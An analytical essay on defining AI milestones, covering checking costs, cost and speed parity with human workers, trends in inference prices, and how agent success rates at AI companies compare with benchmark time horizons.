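The break-even rate depends on how much checking costs compared with the work itself, so a long task can suit an unreliable AI better than a short one. For example, a company might want to rewrite an old program in a newer language, which would take its engineers 400 hours and cost $40,000. It can check the AI's version by running both programs on the same inputs and comparing the results. If an attempt costs $2,000 and the comparison $400, the AI breaks even at a 6% success rate. At a 50% success rate, the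 average cost is $22,400, including the cost of engineers doing the work when the AI fails.

Redwood Research limited its prediction about very large software tasks to this kind of work, tasks that are easy and cheap to verify. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus agrees that recent techniques probably work best in fields such as coding and maths, where a program can verify the answer, and for that reason he argues against inferring broad ability from the results.

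Comparing two programs covers only the inputs that someone tries. The new version could still be insecure, or so badly organised that nobody could change it later. If engineers plan to maintain the new program themselves, they may have to read all of it. Reading 50,000 lines at 500 lines an hour takes 100 hours and costs $10,000, which raises the break-even rate from 6% to 31%. The cost of checking the same task therefore depends on what the company wants to do with the result.

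### When there is more work than reviewers can check

Even a company with good reviewers has a limited number of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal to double pull requests per engineer within a year, with unlimited use of AI tools. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

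The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People were still doing more reviewing than before. With three times as many pull requests, the drop to 21% still means about two-thirds more of them got human comments, but that increase was much smaller than the growth in pull requests.

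Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat, and developers did not start fixing more bugs shortly after AI-written changes. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary because the AI's code was good enough or automated reviewers caught the worst mistakes. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects, including code that becomes harder to maintain over time. The study was also observational and took place at a company well suited to AI tools, so other companies may not get the same result.

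The study suggests that the price of a check in the break-even calculation isn't fixed. When output triples, reviewers have to spend less time on each result, let work queue up, or leave some of it to automated review. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to acceptance. A company that calculated its savings with a $75 check might later be paying for a $25 check that catches fewer mistakes, and its AI would then need a higher success rate to maintain the same quality.

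### Does checked work count as automation?

Some people argue that a 50% success rate is enough for a milestone if humans check the work. A reader's comment under Marcus's essay describes developers who run an agent, review the results, "keep the wins and discard the rest". The reader calls 50% transformative in that setting, but not when nobody checks the output. GDPval supports the economic part of the argument, since GPT-5 saved money in its calculation with a success rate of only 39%.

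The opposing view is that a system that needs a human checker hasn't automated the task. Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success "does not address reliable performance". Human labour also falls by less than the success rate. If the $300 task takes a person three hours and the check takes 45 minutes, an AI with a 46% success rate reduces human work to an average of 2.4 hours. Even an AI that never failed would leave 45 minutes of checking, a quarter of the original work.

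The need for checking is a weak reason to deny that a task is automated if people's work needs checking too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed 89% of pull requests before AI wrote most of them, and the engineers could still program. A fairer comparison includes the cost of reviewing human work. If the $300 task also needs a $75 review when a person does it, the human cost is $375 and the AI breaks even at 23% instead of 28%. Checking puts the AI at a disadvantage only if its work needs more of it than a person's.

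The objection is stronger when the checker must be as skilled as the worker the AI replaces. He and colleagues cite research showing that the ability to check AI code is concentrated among experienced developers, and that prolonged reliance on AI can erode such skills. A company that stopped hiring junior engineers because AI could do their work might eventually run short of people able to check that work.

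A milestone's wording usually determines whether human checking can substitute for reliable AI. HLMI refers to "unaided machines", so work that depends on a human checker doesn't count. The Automated Coder also can't combine a 50% success rate with human review, because a company that had laid off its software engineers would have few people left to check the code. The milestone could still be reached if other AIs checked the code well enough. OpenAI's research intern, by contrast, works under human direction by definition. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort* quotes the company as saying that people still "judge results", which is compatible with the intern milestone but not with HLMI.

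For milestones about cost or productivity, the case for counting checked AI work is stronger than the case against it, provided the definition includes the cost of checking and the mistakes that checking misses.

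## Cost and speed measured against human workers

A condition such as "more cheaply than human workers" can include or leave out the cost of checking, among other costs. Depending on which costs are counted, the same AI can look far cheaper or far more expensive than a person.

### What a cost condition has to specify

Whether an AI is cheaper than a human worker can depend on whether the comparison counts failed attempts by the AI, the human, or both. Suppose a task takes an engineer two hours at $60 an hour, and an AI attempt costs $70. The engineer's attempt costs $120, so the AI is cheaper per attempt. If only half of the AI's attempts succeed, the company pays $140 for each accepted result, and an engineer who always succeeds is cheaper. If engineers finish only 80% of such tasks, each accepted result from them costs $150, and the AI is cheaper again.

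Paying more per attempt can therefore make results cheaper. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a coding agent worked on software problems at several levels of "thinking effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. On one problem, with only the original bug report as instructions, the agent succeeded in 47% of runs at low effort and 99% at high effort. High effort is cheaper per solved problem as long as a run costs less than 2.1 times as much as a low-effort run. A more structured description of the same problem raised success to 99.6% across all effort levels, though writing one takes time. On three of the other four problems, the agent nearly always succeeded even at low effort, so spending more did not help.

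If checking is free and the person always succeeds, the AI breaks even when its success rate equals its cost divided by the person's. An AI that costs a tenth as much is therefore cheaper only if it succeeds more than 10% of the time. It is cheaper on tasks up to its 10% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 10% of the time, which can be calculated as a multiple of its 50% horizon using the conversion formulas for time horizons.

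| AI's cost as a share of the person's | Longest task on which the AI is cheaper, constant-failure model | Longest task, logistic curve with METR's average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × the 50% horizon | 1 × the 50% horizon |
| 10% | 3.3 × | About 13 × |
| 1% | 6.6 × | About 200 × |

If the AI's price falls from a tenth to a hundredth of the person's, the longest task on which it is still cheaper, counting failed attempts, only doubles under the constant-failure model but becomes about 16 times longer under the logistic curve. Whether low prices can make up for failures on long tasks therefore depends on how the success rate falls with task length, which is uncertain and also determines the 99% horizon.

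The AI's price is also ambiguous. The easiest figure to find is the list price per million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, describes several discounts that can make the real price lower, including undisclosed deals for large customers. One model in Zhu's data had three prices at its release, depending on the seller.

A price per token is a poor guide to the price of a task unless the mix of tokens is known. Zhu's price index weights input and output prices three to one. In the coding runs of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, output was 3.6% of the tokens at low effort but 54% of the bill. Cached input, which is text the model had already processed, was 90% of the tokens and 27% of the bill.

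Because of fixed costs, whether an AI is cheaper than a human worker depends on how much people use it. If a company spends $200,000 on connecting an AI to its systems and then saves $50 per task, the AI is cheaper only after 4,000 tasks. Training is a larger fixed cost. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of training the leading language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Customers pay a share of that cost only if prices cover it, and Zhu warns that subsidised prices may be far from cost. A milestone based on what customers pay could therefore be met during a price war and no longer be met after it ends.

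### What an hour of agent work costs

The table above assumes that an AI's price grows in proportion to the length of the task, as a person's pay does. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) examines this assumption using a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results. Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the price of attempting a task as long as the agent's 50% horizon, divided by that horizon. The horizon is measured in human working time, so a $20 attempt at a two-hour task costs $10 an hour even if the agent finishes in ten minutes.

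For each agent, METR's chart shows how the 50% horizon grows as spending per task increases. Human software engineers cost about $120 an hour, whatever the task's length. The agents' horizons grow quickly at first and then level off, because more computing then adds little. Ord marks two points on each curve. At the "sweet spot", the hourly cost is lowest. Below this point, a 1% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and above it by less. At the "saturation point", a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

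| | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its curve levels off |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 on 90-minute tasks |
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

An attempt by GPT-5 costs about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour task, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. Two hours is GPT-5's 50% horizon, where half the attempts fail, so each success costs about $480, or $240 per hour of human work. That is twice what the engineer costs, although a single attempt costs about the same as the engineer.

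Agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend partly reflects spending that cannot continue, and practical use of AI agents will fall further behind it.

Ord acknowledges that the evidence is limited. He compared only a few models, and he plotted cost against horizon instead of release date. The chart's prices for OpenAI's models were apparently estimates based on the older o1, and he suspects they are several times too high. If o3's real price were a third of the estimate, its $350 an hour would fall to about $117, just below the engineer's pay, before counting failures. In a second METR chart, which includes more models and counts tokens instead of dollars, longer horizons also appear to require more computing.

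METR told Ord that he could not use its total bills to answer his question, because it runs each agent until performance stops improving and sometimes spends many times more than the agent needed to reach that level.

### The Remote Labor Index

On longer and more varied work, agents may fail so often that their price hardly matters. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, most of them for clients, in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The freelancers reported that the projects took an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200.

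Each AI agent received the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work was at least as good as the freelancer's.

Manus, the best of the six agents tested in October 2025, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had a rate of 2.1%, but Grok's successes were worth $858 and Sonnet's $1,280. A milestone that requires AI to do "most work" has to specify whether that means most projects or most of the dollar value.

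Mazeika and colleagues also measure how much AI lowers the price of the whole set of projects, which they call autoflation. For each project they take the cheapest acceptable result, from a person or any of the AIs, and compute

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest costs) / (sum of the human costs)

Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them, or $1,000 in total. An AI completes the first for $5 and the second for $250, and fails at the third. The cheapest way to complete each project costs $5, $200 and $700, which adds up to $905, so autoflation is 9.5%.

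This measure combines success and price, so an AI that succeeds but costs too much gets no credit. But it leaves out the cost of failed attempts and the cost to the client of checking which attempts succeeded. In the example, if the client had tried the AI on all three projects and the failed third attempt had cost $50, the client would have paid $305 for the three attempts and $700 for a person to do the last project. The total of $1,005 would make the real saving negative.

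Evaluators needed 11.4 minutes on average to judge a result, less than 2% of the 11.5 hours that the median project takes. However, they could compare each result with a professional's finished version, which a client normally doesn't have.

At these success rates, even a free Manus would have reduced the bill by only 1.2%, so price was not the obstacle. These agents are now several generations old, and the index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. More recent evidence suggests that quality still limits AI on real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

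Whether an AI is cheaper than a human also depends on which wage is used. The freelancers earned about $22 an hour on average, while the professionals in GDPval cost about $54 and the engineers in METR's chart $120. An AI that costs $40 per hour of human work is cheaper than the professionals and engineers but nearly twice as expensive as the freelancers.

### Do AI costs fall or rise?

An AI can also succeed at a price that no employer would pay. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a high-compute version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a test made up of visual puzzles. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord guessed that a person hired online would solve one of these puzzles for less than $5, at least 600 times less. Published estimates of how AI costs are changing range from a steep fall to a steep rise, so it is unclear whether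 such a gap would close quickly.

| What the researchers measured | What they held constant | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token | Performance of GPT-3.5 | 2022–2024 | Falls about 19-fold |
| Cost per benchmark question (Epoch AI) | Score | Since 2023 | Falls about 13-fold |
| Cost of a benchmark run (Gundlach and colleagues) | Score | 2024–2025 | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
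| List price per token (Zhu) | Estimated capability | January 2025 – July 2026 | Falls about 40% |
| Price per completed task (Zhu) | Estimated capability | April 2025 – July 2026 | No clear change |
| Cost of a benchmark run (Gundlach and colleagues) | Nothing: always the best model available | 2024–2025 | Rises 3- to 18-fold |

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index for a fall in price from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in about two years. A token price doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses, and newer models often write much longer reasoning before they answer.

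Gundlach and colleagues calculated what each model cost to run on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest market price. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (very hard multiple-choice science questions), 11.7-fold on competition maths and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). The software estimate rests on 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval includes both a 32-fold fall and a rise. SWE-bench Verified is also the closest of the three benchmarks to milestones for automated software engineering.

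Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues use an example to explain how both can be true. If computing for AI becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement in score requires 100 times as much of it, the cost of getting the best score rises tenfold.

This supports Ord's concern about the newest agents, but the effect differs by field. On GPQA, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending, and the best models' scores rose 48% faster than cost-adjusted scores. On the benchmarks for software and maths, they rose 12% and 14% faster, respectively. Higher spending therefore explains little of the progress in those fields, possibly because they benefited more from training by trial and error.

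Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, objects that his analysis of METR's chart includes only models that were among the best at their release, so it cannot show how much cheaper the same ability later becomes. For example, a score of about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark required 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 but 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

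Epoch AI later measured the fall in cost more systematically. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that Luke Emberson and David Roodman took five benchmarks in maths, science and games and tracked the cheapest model that reached each score over time. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter. In January 2025, getting 81% of GPQA questions right with o3 cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Few customers would save this much, because the calculation assumes that they always switch to the cheapest model. Developers may also train their models for these particular tests.

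Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability estimate for each model and found that, across the market, list prices at a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% confidence interval 10% to 59%). Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so following each model's own price gives a fall of only 7%. Almost all of the decline came from new models that were more capable than their predecessors and cost about as much. The decline happened in 2025, and prices did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

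Even the 40% depends on which benchmarks are included. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that the answers may have been in some models' training data. Without those six, the estimated decline falls to about 30% a year, and two of the three versions of the estimate are compatible with no decline.

For cost parity, the price of a finished task matters more than the price of a token, but Zhu's data don't show clearly whether the price per task is rising or falling. Depending on the method, the estimates range from a fall of about 40% a year to a rise of about 120%, and all of their confidence intervals include zero change. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn a result for completed tasks that appeared in an earlier version of the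 paper.

These findings don't contradict Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold fall. Zhu's data on completed tasks include only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest in Emberson and Roodman's data, and the two studies answer different questions. Emberson and Roodman's measure follows the cheapest model that can do a fixed task, which suits a forecaster who wants to know when some AI will do that task cheaply. A forecaster who wants to know what AI work costs companies in general needs something closer to Zhu's measure, but nobody has reliable figures for completed tasks yet.

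### Whether a milestone needs a cost condition

AI can meet a milestone that has no cost condition and still change almost nothing. An AI that needs $3,000 to solve a puzzle a person would solve for $5 will not replace that person, and a forecast of when AI "can" do a job is of little use to workers if no employer could afford the AI. Gundlach and colleagues add that high costs may limit the best abilities to a few wealthy organisations. A cost condition, such as Epoch AI's $300 cap on the Erdős problems, also stops developers from getting a result just by spending more.

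The main argument against a cost condition is that costs fall soon after the first success. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If its cost fell tenfold a year, it would be $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. The delay until cost parity is

ln(first cost / human cost) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

If the first AI success costs $50,000 and a person would charge $2,000 for the same task, the AI costs 25 times as much. If its cost fell tenfold each year, the AI would match the person's price 1.4 years after that first success. With a fivefold fall each year, it would take two years, and with Zhu's 40% annual fall, more than six.

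The delay could also be shorter. According to Hindustan Times, Emberson and Roodman found that costs fell by 66% a quarter when a level of performance was new and by 32% a quarter two years later. At the faster rate, a 25-fold gap would close in about nine months. Costs may fall faster at first because the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up.

However, all the estimates of a faster fall in cost come from benchmarks. Much of that fall comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If a cheap copy matches the original on test questions but fails more often on real work, benchmarks will show cost parity with human workers too early.

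An AI system can also matter while it still costs more than a human worker. A pharmaceutical company might pay $50,000 for work that an employee could do for $2,000 if the result comes a month earlier, and a government might pay as much to attack another country's network. A cost condition can therefore exclude the event that people want to forecast when a milestone is about danger or scientific discovery, but it is essential for milestones about jobs and wages. Forecasting one date with the condition and one without it would show how long the first success is likely to remain too expensive for wide use.

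### Human working time and the AI's own speed

Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people, so they set no condition on how fast the AI must work. According to METR, AIs that succeed at a task are usually much faster than people. In GDPval, however, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as people before review and rework were counted, and only 12% faster afterward.

The measured speedups for people who work with AI are similarly modest. According to Lifland and colleagues, a METR study published in early 2026 found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

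A speed condition can refer to the time one task takes or to the amount of work finished in a day. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. A clerk processes a claim in ten minutes, and an AI takes an hour. The AI is six times slower on each claim, but 50 copies running day and night can process 1,200 claims a day. If customers can wait until the next morning for an answer, the AI's slowness does not harm the insurer.

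Extra copies don't help when each step has to happen at a particular moment. If an AI on the telephone pauses for 20 seconds before each of 15 replies, the caller waits through five minutes of silence, and running 50 copies would not shorten it. The pressure to answer immediately may be one reason Sierra's voice agents completed far fewer tasks than GPT-5 did in writing, though misheard words could explain part of the difference. A car's software has even less time to respond. In these cases the AI gains little from being much faster than a person, but fails if it is much slower.

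A robot can meet every condition of a milestone except speed. If the robot that takes ten minutes to fold a shirt costs $20,000 and works 16 hours a day for 350 days a year, it folds 168,000 shirts in five years, at about 12 cents each. A shop assistant who folds a shirt in one minute and earns $18 an hour costs 30 cents a shirt. Before repairs and electricity, the robot easily meets a cost condition, but it is ten times too slow for the AI Impacts laundry milestone.

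The cost figure is more useful to the shop owner as long as there is room for ten robots and no customer is waiting for the shirt.

### Why some definitions demand more than human speed

The definition of a superhuman coder requires an AI to work 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer because it is meant to identify when AI would speed up AI research. An AI that matched human speed could replace the engineers without making any single project faster. Running many copies helps only with work that can be divided. If a project has 100 steps that each depend on the previous one, a thousand copies working at human speed would finish it no sooner than one copy.

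Even a very fast coder speeds up research only as far as coding was holding it back. If coding takes up a share *f* of a project's time and AI does it *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If coding takes up half of a 40-hour week, a coder that works 30 times as fast shortens the week to 20.7 hours, a speedup of 1.9 times. Even an infinitely fast coder would only double the speed, because the other 20 hours go to work such as choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and discussing the results. If a training run occupies the company's computers for two weeks, writing its code faster does not shorten the run.

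Kokotajlo estimates that an Automated Coder corresponds to a coding uplift of 20, which implies that eight hours of a person's work would shrink to 24 minutes. Those 24 minutes would have to cover everything people still do on the task, including any waiting for the AI. An engineer who supervises several agents at once can use the waiting time for other tasks, but the remaining human work still limits the uplift, however fast the models are.

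Agents also have to wait for other systems and organisations. An agent may finish a change to a bank's software in five minutes and then wait two days for a security review, or design in an hour a clinical trial that takes three years to run. Benchmarks tend to leave out such work because it is hard to score. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, excluded jobs whose results appear only after a wait, such as improving a website's search ranking. Benchmark timings therefore probably overstate how much faster whole jobs would become.

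Faster responses also cost more. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest provider of each model partly because providers trade price against response time. A company could meet a speed condition with one service and a cost condition with a slower, cheaper one, without having any system that meets both. The definition of the superhuman coder prevents this by requiring the system to reach the specified speed using no more than 5% of the company's computing power.

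How much that 5% provides changes quickly, because Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

A milestone needs a speed condition when a late result is worthless, as in driving and conversation, or when the milestone concerns the pace of research. For most office work the condition makes little difference, since AI that succeeds at all is usually faster than people. Requiring many times human speed can even cause a milestone to miss an important change. An AI that matched a company's engineers at lower cost but worked only twice as fast could put them out of work years before it counted as a superhuman coder, though it could qualify as an Automated Coder.

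## Success rates of agents at work inside AI companies

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real jobs hard, such as vague instructions. In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published records of how their own staff use agents for AI research, where such problems are common. But each company defined success in its own way, and outsiders can't check the underlying data.

### OpenAI's two reports

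OpenAI published its first report in September 2026. An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long each would take a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

OpenAI's November report extended the figures to October. It counted a task as a success if the agent finished without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

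This method can make agents look better or worse than they are. If the outcome of a fifth of all tasks was uncertain and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The classifier may also accept flawed work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that people have to correct. On the other hand, the rule against intervention is strict. An agent that needs one sentence of clarification and then does three hours of good work presumably doesn't count as a success, even though it saved the researcher time.

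Success rates also vary widely around these averages, depending on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar and from a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Estimated success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
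| Communication, overall | 69% |
| Analysis, overall | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure, overall | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

In the earlier example of a $300 task with a $75 check, an AI broke even at a success rate of 28%. At those prices, agents would save a lot of money on monitoring and lose money on inference code. Whether AI meets a milestone of doing "most research tasks" would depend heavily on how finely someone divides research into tasks.

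### How the choice of tasks affects the trend

Researchers decide which tasks to give agents, and their choices changed during the year. OpenAI warned that this may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). Suppose researchers give agents only monitoring and inference code tasks, and the agents succeed at the rates in the table. The average success rate is 43% if a third of the tasks are monitoring and 52% if half are, although the agents are no better.

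Something like this may have happened. OpenAI's September report describes notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. The report measured use by the amount of text the agents produced, so the number of tasks may have changed less.

Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide part of the improvement. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, outside the company. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks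 can differ greatly in difficulty.

These figures exclude work that researchers don't delegate. If researchers delegate half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents finish 46% of those unaided, agents complete 23% of all tasks of that length unaided. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output in the September report.

Spending on agents rose faster than their success rates. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work per day in October, up from $1,500 in September and a little over $600 in mid-August. The top tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day. An engineer at the $120 an hour in METR's chart costs $960 for an eight-hour day. The daily totals include failed attempts, and running a model presumably costs OpenAI less than its list price. Without a cost per finished task, these totals don't show whether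 agents have reached cost parity.

### Google's chart and Anthropic's index

Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success by task length with its model Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covers only one period, so it cannot show a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, but finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

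Anthropic measures how much of its research and development its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic weights each task by human working time, so one 20-hour task counts as much as 20 one-hour tasks. Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

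Anthropic's 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic's figure is a share of all its AI research and development, while OpenAI's is a share of the tasks that researchers delegated. The two companies may also score the same session differently. In an example from Anthropic, Claude finds the fault in a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and asks an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude seems to have led this task. Under OpenAI's rule, the result might depend on whether the engineer's answer counted as an intervention.

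Anthropic's index also doesn't report a success rate. Claude can lead a task and produce a result that the team later throws away, so a milestone based on the index would show how much responsibility people give the AI rather than how often it succeeds.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the OpenAI and Google records to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He writes that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark estimates are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. He also says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

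Naam's benchmark figures are predictions, because METR has published no time horizons for the newest models. He estimates them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points. His ratios imply horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. The longest 80% horizon in METR's own data is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that instead would reduce the gaps to 15-fold at OpenAI and 27-fold at Google, but this probably understates them, since OpenAI had stronger models by October.

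OpenAI's own two success rates can serve as a rough check on the 16-minute figure. The table shows the results of fitting a logistic curve like METR's to those rates, with task lengths set to 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon on the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
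| 80% horizon on the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result matches Naam's, although he reached his figure by adjusting OpenAI's data upwards. The curve also fits his claim that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than forecast. On the curve, the 80% horizon rose by about 30% in seven months, while the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold. Agents improved more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve, as happened with Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks.

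An 80% horizon estimated from these figures is very uncertain, however. It would be 24 minutes if the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, and about 10 minutes if it had been 37%. Changes in what researchers delegate could easily move a success rate by two percentage points, so they may partly explain the apparent slow growth at 80%.

### Why real tasks give shorter horizons

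Part of the gap comes from measuring different people's working time. METR bases its task lengths on how long skilled people who are new to the project take, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. A job that takes OpenAI's own engineer 16 minutes might then take one of METR's testers 160 minutes. Correcting for a tenfold difference would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about threefold at OpenAI and from 41-fold to about fourfold at Google. In METR's small comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which would leave a gap of about twofold to sevenfold at OpenAI.

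But this correction holds only if OpenAI's estimates describe its own staff. Its September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, and Johnston and colleagues use "an experienced human". If the estimates describe a capable outsider, they are already close to METR's definition and the full gap remains. Someone guessing a task's length from the request may also think mainly of the work itself and forget the time a newcomer would spend finding the right file.

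Errors in the estimated task lengths also shorten the measured 80% horizon. Suppose there are equal numbers of 15-minute and four-hour tasks, and agents succeed on 90% of the shorter ones and 40% of the longer ones. If the estimates wrongly place a fifth of each group in the other, the measured success rates are 80% and 50%. The 80% horizon then appears to be 15 minutes when it is longer. METR's task lengths also contain errors, but it timed people on many of its shorter tasks.

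Vague or impossible requests matter even more. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to "find out why the run is slow" when the cause is in a system the agent can't access. If the agent fails 15% of requests at every length for such reasons, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. At METR's average slope, its 80% horizon would be about a fifth as long, even though its ability is the same.

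Naam's 16-minute figure includes an allowance for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. He says uncertainty about the size of this allowance doesn't change his overall conclusions. The nine-minute figure for Google seems to include no such allowance, which may explain some of the difference between the two companies.

Whether to make this allowance depends on the purpose. Someone asking what a model could do with good instructions should leave out the impossible requests, but an employer who wants to hand over a job can't leave them out, because working out what a vague request means is part of the job.

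Expert speed and the uncertain benchmark estimate could therefore explain most of the gap at OpenAI, but only if its task lengths are based on how long the work takes people who know the project well. It is easier to defend Naam's broader point that a benchmark horizon of several hours at 80% doesn't mean a researcher can expect an agent to succeed four times in five on ordinary tasks of that length.

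### Responses from forecasters and evaluators

Statements by METR's staff and the AI Futures Project that are relevant to the comparison predate Naam's post, but several agree with part of his argument. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take METR's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. She still concluded that her January forecasts for software had been much too cautious.

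*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong post, quotes METR's suggestions for why agents do better on MirrorCode, another set of coding tasks, than on METR's own suite. MirrorCode's tasks may have "a precise, checkable specification", or AI companies may already train on similar tasks. Either explanation would suggest weaker results on loosely described research work. Naam credits METR with understanding this limitation and working to improve its benchmarks.

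He also acknowledges that the *AI 2027* forecasters expected a gap between benchmarks and real work. His criticism applies less to the AI Futures Project's newer method, which since August has relied on uplift instead of task length. thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the group shortened its forecasts in November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

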